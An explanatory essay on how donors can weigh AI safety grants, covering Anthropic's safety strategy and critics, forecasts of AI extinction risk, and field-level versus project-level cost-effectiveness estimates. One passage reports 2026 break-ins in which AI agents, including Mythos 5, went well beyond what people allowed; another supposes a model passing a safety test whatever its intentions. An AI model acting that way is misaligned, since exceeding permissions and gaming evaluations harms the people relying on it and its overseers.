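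Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier raises standards for everyone by showing that AI can be built responsibly. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei listed nine decisions that hurt Anthropic commercially. For example, Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks this delay probably gave up much of a several-month lead. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson says the company wants AI developers to compete on safety.

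These decisions are evidence that Anthropic has paid for safety. They aren't evidence that its rivals followed, and the strategy depends on rivals following.

Anthropic can also be safer than its rivals and still not be safe enough to call safe. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that the Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first of nine companies, with a C+. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic.

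In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of MIRI (So8res, 2026) doesn't claim to know whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. But he thinks anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, those circumstances can get worse because looser commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further.

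Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks the verdict on Anthropic depends on how hard the problem is. The company looks very good if careful engineering by people who care about safety is enough, but its care won't be enough if the problem is much harder than that. A donor's estimate of difficulty can therefore change whether a grant to such a company's safety work does good or harm, as well as how much. This worry applies less to an independent security or testing group, but even its work can reassure people too much.

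### Forecasters without a track record

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe rely on judgement and differ widely. In 2021, the researcher Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers for the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The answers listed by 80,000 Hours range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a difference of 13 points on 80,000 Hours' rating scale.

A 2022 forecasting tournament found a smaller gap. AI experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, put it at 0.38%.

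Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more:

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
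| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. The institute also found no clear link between someone's short-run accuracy and their view of long-run risk, so these results don't show that the experts are right about extinction.

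A donor who starts by trusting both groups equally would estimate a 1.7% chance of extinction. The experts' average probability for the four AI results was about 2.5 times as high as the superforecasters'. If the donor therefore trusts the experts 2.5 times as much, the estimate rises to 2.3%. Even complete trust in the experts would raise it only to 3%, which would add half a point to the scale score. The results so far can't change a ranking by much, and the next large group of questions won't resolve until 2030.

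The estimates also change with discussion. In another exercise, superforecasters started with a median of 0.3% for Carlsmith's question, and their combined forecast rose to 1% after they discussed the arguments as a team. An estimate that can triple after a discussion isn't very firm, though the discussion may well have improved it.

A donor may not need a firm estimate of the chance of extinction. Among 8 billion people, a 0.38% chance means about 30 million expected deaths, and a 3% chance means 240 million. Both numbers are so large that whether a grant is worth making will often depend more on whether it would reduce the risk at all than on which estimate is right.

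### Is the danger itself overrated?

According to 80,000 Hours, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* that future AI systems will be tools that people control, not agents with their own goals. If they are right, most of the risk from loss of control disappears, but much of the risk from misuse remains.

80,000 Hours replies that companies intend to automate human work and that keeping a person involved may make the results worse, as it already does in chess. Companies would then have a strong incentive to let AI systems set their own sub-goals and act alone.

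The break-ins of 2026 support part of each view. The agents went well beyond what people had allowed, which a tool wouldn't do. But Mythos 5 was apparently trying to finish its task, and ordinary security measures reduced the danger, much as they do with other technologies.

The philosopher David Thorstad is sceptical of existential-risk estimates in general. In the podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, he discusses the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. His paper *High risk, low reward* challenges the idea that reducing a risk is always more valuable when the risk is larger.

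Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of extinction every century. On average it will survive nine more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the later risk, raises that average to ten. If the risk is instead 1% every century, removing this century's risk raises the average from 99 centuries to 100, which is also a gain of one century.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 10% this century and 0.1% in every later one, removing this century's risk adds 100 centuries to humanity's expected future. So anyone who values AI safety because it protects a vast future is also predicting that later centuries will be much safer. Someone who mainly wants to save people alive today doesn't need that prediction, because removing a 10% risk saves ten times as many of them in expectation as removing a 1% risk.

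### One grant, rated two ways

Many of these problems are smaller for a single project than for a whole field. A hypothetical example is a $2 million grant to a team that wants to build a test of how AI agents behave after working for several days.

A field-level rating depends only on the size of the field and its tractability. Suppose the field spends $1.85 billion a year and doubling that would solve 10% of AI risk. The $2 million grant is 0.11% of a year's spending, so it should remove about 0.011% of the risk. Any other grant of that size in the field would get the same figure.

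A project-level estimate follows the work step by step. These figures are also invented:

- chance that the team produces a usable test: 50%
- chance that a leading developer then adopts it and wouldn't have built one anyway: 30%
- reduction in AI risk if that happens: 0.2%
- chance that a pass creates false confidence, which adds 0.5% to AI risk: 10%

If a developer adopts the test, the expected reduction is 0.2% − (0.1 × 0.5%), or 0.15%. Multiplying by 0.5 and 0.3 gives 0.023%, about twice the field-level figure.

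If the grantmaker phones a few developers and learns that most are already building similar tests, the 30% falls to 5%. If a specialist says that a clever model would probably pass the test whatever its intentions, the chance of false confidence rises to 40%.

| What the grantmaker has learned | Field-level rating | Project-level estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.011% | 0.023% |
| Developers are building similar tests | 0.011% | 0.004% |
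| False confidence is 40% likely | 0.011% | 0% |

A few conversations can change the decision, but the field-level rating can't include what the grantmaker learned from them. The project-level estimate is still only as reliable as its least reliable input, here the 0.2%, which nobody can measure.

The grantmaker can check that guess against the field-level figure. $1.85 billion would pay for 925 such grants, which would remove about 21% of AI risk at 0.023% each. That is twice the reduction assumed in the field-level rating for a doubling, which is believable for an unusually good project. If the estimate had been 0.2% per grant, the same money would have removed more than all the risk, and the grantmaker would know that something was wrong.

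Grantmakers often reason this way without the numbers. Founders Pledge explains a $100,000 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, by describing what the money will pay for (polling and communications to defend the UK's AI safety institutions), what the group has already done and why the work is urgent. Donors can check whether the polling happened, but they will find it much harder to learn whether the institutions would have survived without it.

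### Other ways to decide

A donor can't use project-level judgement to decide which projects to look at, and a grantmaker who picks the best of 30 proposals will still tend to overrate the winner. So donors have reason to combine project-level judgement with other methods.

A full cost-effectiveness model, like the one Cook and Corlouer built for the timing of spending, can include harm, deadlines and other funders' reactions. But each extra guess adds error. If every input is off by half an order of magnitude, multiplying three of them gives a typical error of a factor of 7, and multiplying five gives a factor of 13. A model is most useful for finding out which guess matters most, so that somebody can investigate it. Running the model with an optimist's inputs and then a pessimist's is also useful, because a person's worldview tends to shift several guesses in the same direction.

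Paying for that investigation first can be worth the money. Suppose a safe project would do 1 unit of good with $2 million. A riskier project has a 20% chance of doing 6 units of good and an 80% chance of doing 1 unit of harm, which averages 0.4 units of good, so the donor should choose the safe project. If a $100,000 pilot could reveal whether the risky project would do good or harm, the donor could expect about 1.9 units from the same $2 million budget. Even a pilot that is right only 70% of the time raises the expected value to about 1.16 units.

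The method works less well for judging whether a project would prevent a catastrophe, because no pilot can show that. It also takes time, which may be scarce.

A large funder has a good reason to spread its money across subfields. Suppose ten subfields each receive $100 million a year and have logarithmic returns. Putting $1 billion into one of them gives about 3.5 doublings, while dividing it equally gives one doubling in each, or ten altogether. A small donor's gift hardly changes any subfield's budget, so spreading it mainly limits the damage from a bad choice, and it doesn't help if every project depends on the same mistaken assumption.

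Grantmakers could gradually build the missing track record by making forecasts with set dates. Before making the grant for agent tests, the grantmaker could write down a 50% chance that a leading developer will use the test by the end of 2028. One such forecast is too few to judge the grantmaker's accuracy, but if only four out of 20 come true, the grantmaker was almost certainly too optimistic. If the 50% forecasts were accurate and the projects independent, four or fewer would come true about 0.6% of the time.

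This would check a grantmaker's judgement about adoption and delivery, but not about extinction. To link near-term evidence to the long-term risk, one exercise brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. A donor can also choose such questions, and decide in advance which answers would be a reason to give more, give less or stop.

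### When an ITN rating is still worth making

The framework works best for quick comparisons between similar, narrow problems, such as malaria and diabetes, because raters can picture a solution to each and their errors are likely to be of similar size. Comparing AI risk as a whole with malaria is much less reliable, because the two differ in almost every respect that the scores are meant to summarise.

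A rating also helps people inside the field decide where to start looking. In *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, Dickens chose to study policy advocacy instead of technical research mainly because advocacy is much more neglected. He also noted that people with more expertise were already looking for neglected research ideas. A rating is good enough for this purpose because a mistake wastes some research time rather than a large grant.

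Funders can then judge specific projects instead of whole problems. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* sets out the broad areas the funder supports, but its grantmakers have also published a list of specific projects they want people to start. Specific projects are a better place to begin in an area where few people work. When only three people work on something, what three more would achieve depends on who they are and what they would do.
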